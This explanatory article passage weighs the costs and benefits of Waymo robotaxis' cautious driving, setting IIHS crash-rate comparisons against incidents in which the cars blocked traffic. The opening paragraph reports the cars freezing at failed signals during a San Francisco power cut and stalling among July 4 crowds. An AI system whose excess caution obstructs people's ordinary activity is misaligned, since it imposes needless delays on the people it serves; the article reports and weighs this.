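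The cars were also still too passive at times, and their caution delayed thousands of people without anyone exploiting it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections where the signals had failed and blocked traffic. On July 4, 2026, they got stuck among the crowds and cars around the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the Waymos had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo, while Waymo pointed to other large events it had handled successfully.

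### What caution costs and what it buys

The best independent evidence on injuries comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. They read the report of every robotaxi crash and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

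| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

(The last two rows count crashes between two vehicles.)

Sudden stops for people in the road could cause more rear-end crashes. The Star mentions a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a result that Waymo disputed. Teoh and colleagues found fewer such crashes, but there were only 13, so the 40% difference could be due to chance.

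The figures are even less certain for pedestrians and cyclists, whom the stopping rule protects most directly. The Waymos had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few for a useful comparison. GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) cites Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. GrowSF is an advocacy group that supports the cars, but the figure is plausible for a car that stops whenever someone is close.

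Part of the difference in injuries isn't due to driving. About half of the Waymos in reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In San Francisco, where most of the reported harassment took place, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, is more sceptical and says we don't know.

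The independent data end in December 2024, so they can't show whether assertive driving has made the cars more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues mention one later crash, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's own figures showed 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in late 2025 and 90% fewer in early 2026. But these are running totals that include years of earlier driving, so a recent rise in crashes could take a long time to show up.

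At the rates in the table, robotaxis driving 4 million miles a week would have about five fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers covering the same distance. If people who took advantage of the cars delayed them by 10 seconds per mile, the cars would lose about 11,000 hours a week, or roughly 2,300 hours for each crash avoided. The 10 seconds is a guess, since nobody has published the real delay. Even if the cars yielded less, they would keep some of the safety benefit, because they never drive drunk or look at a phone.
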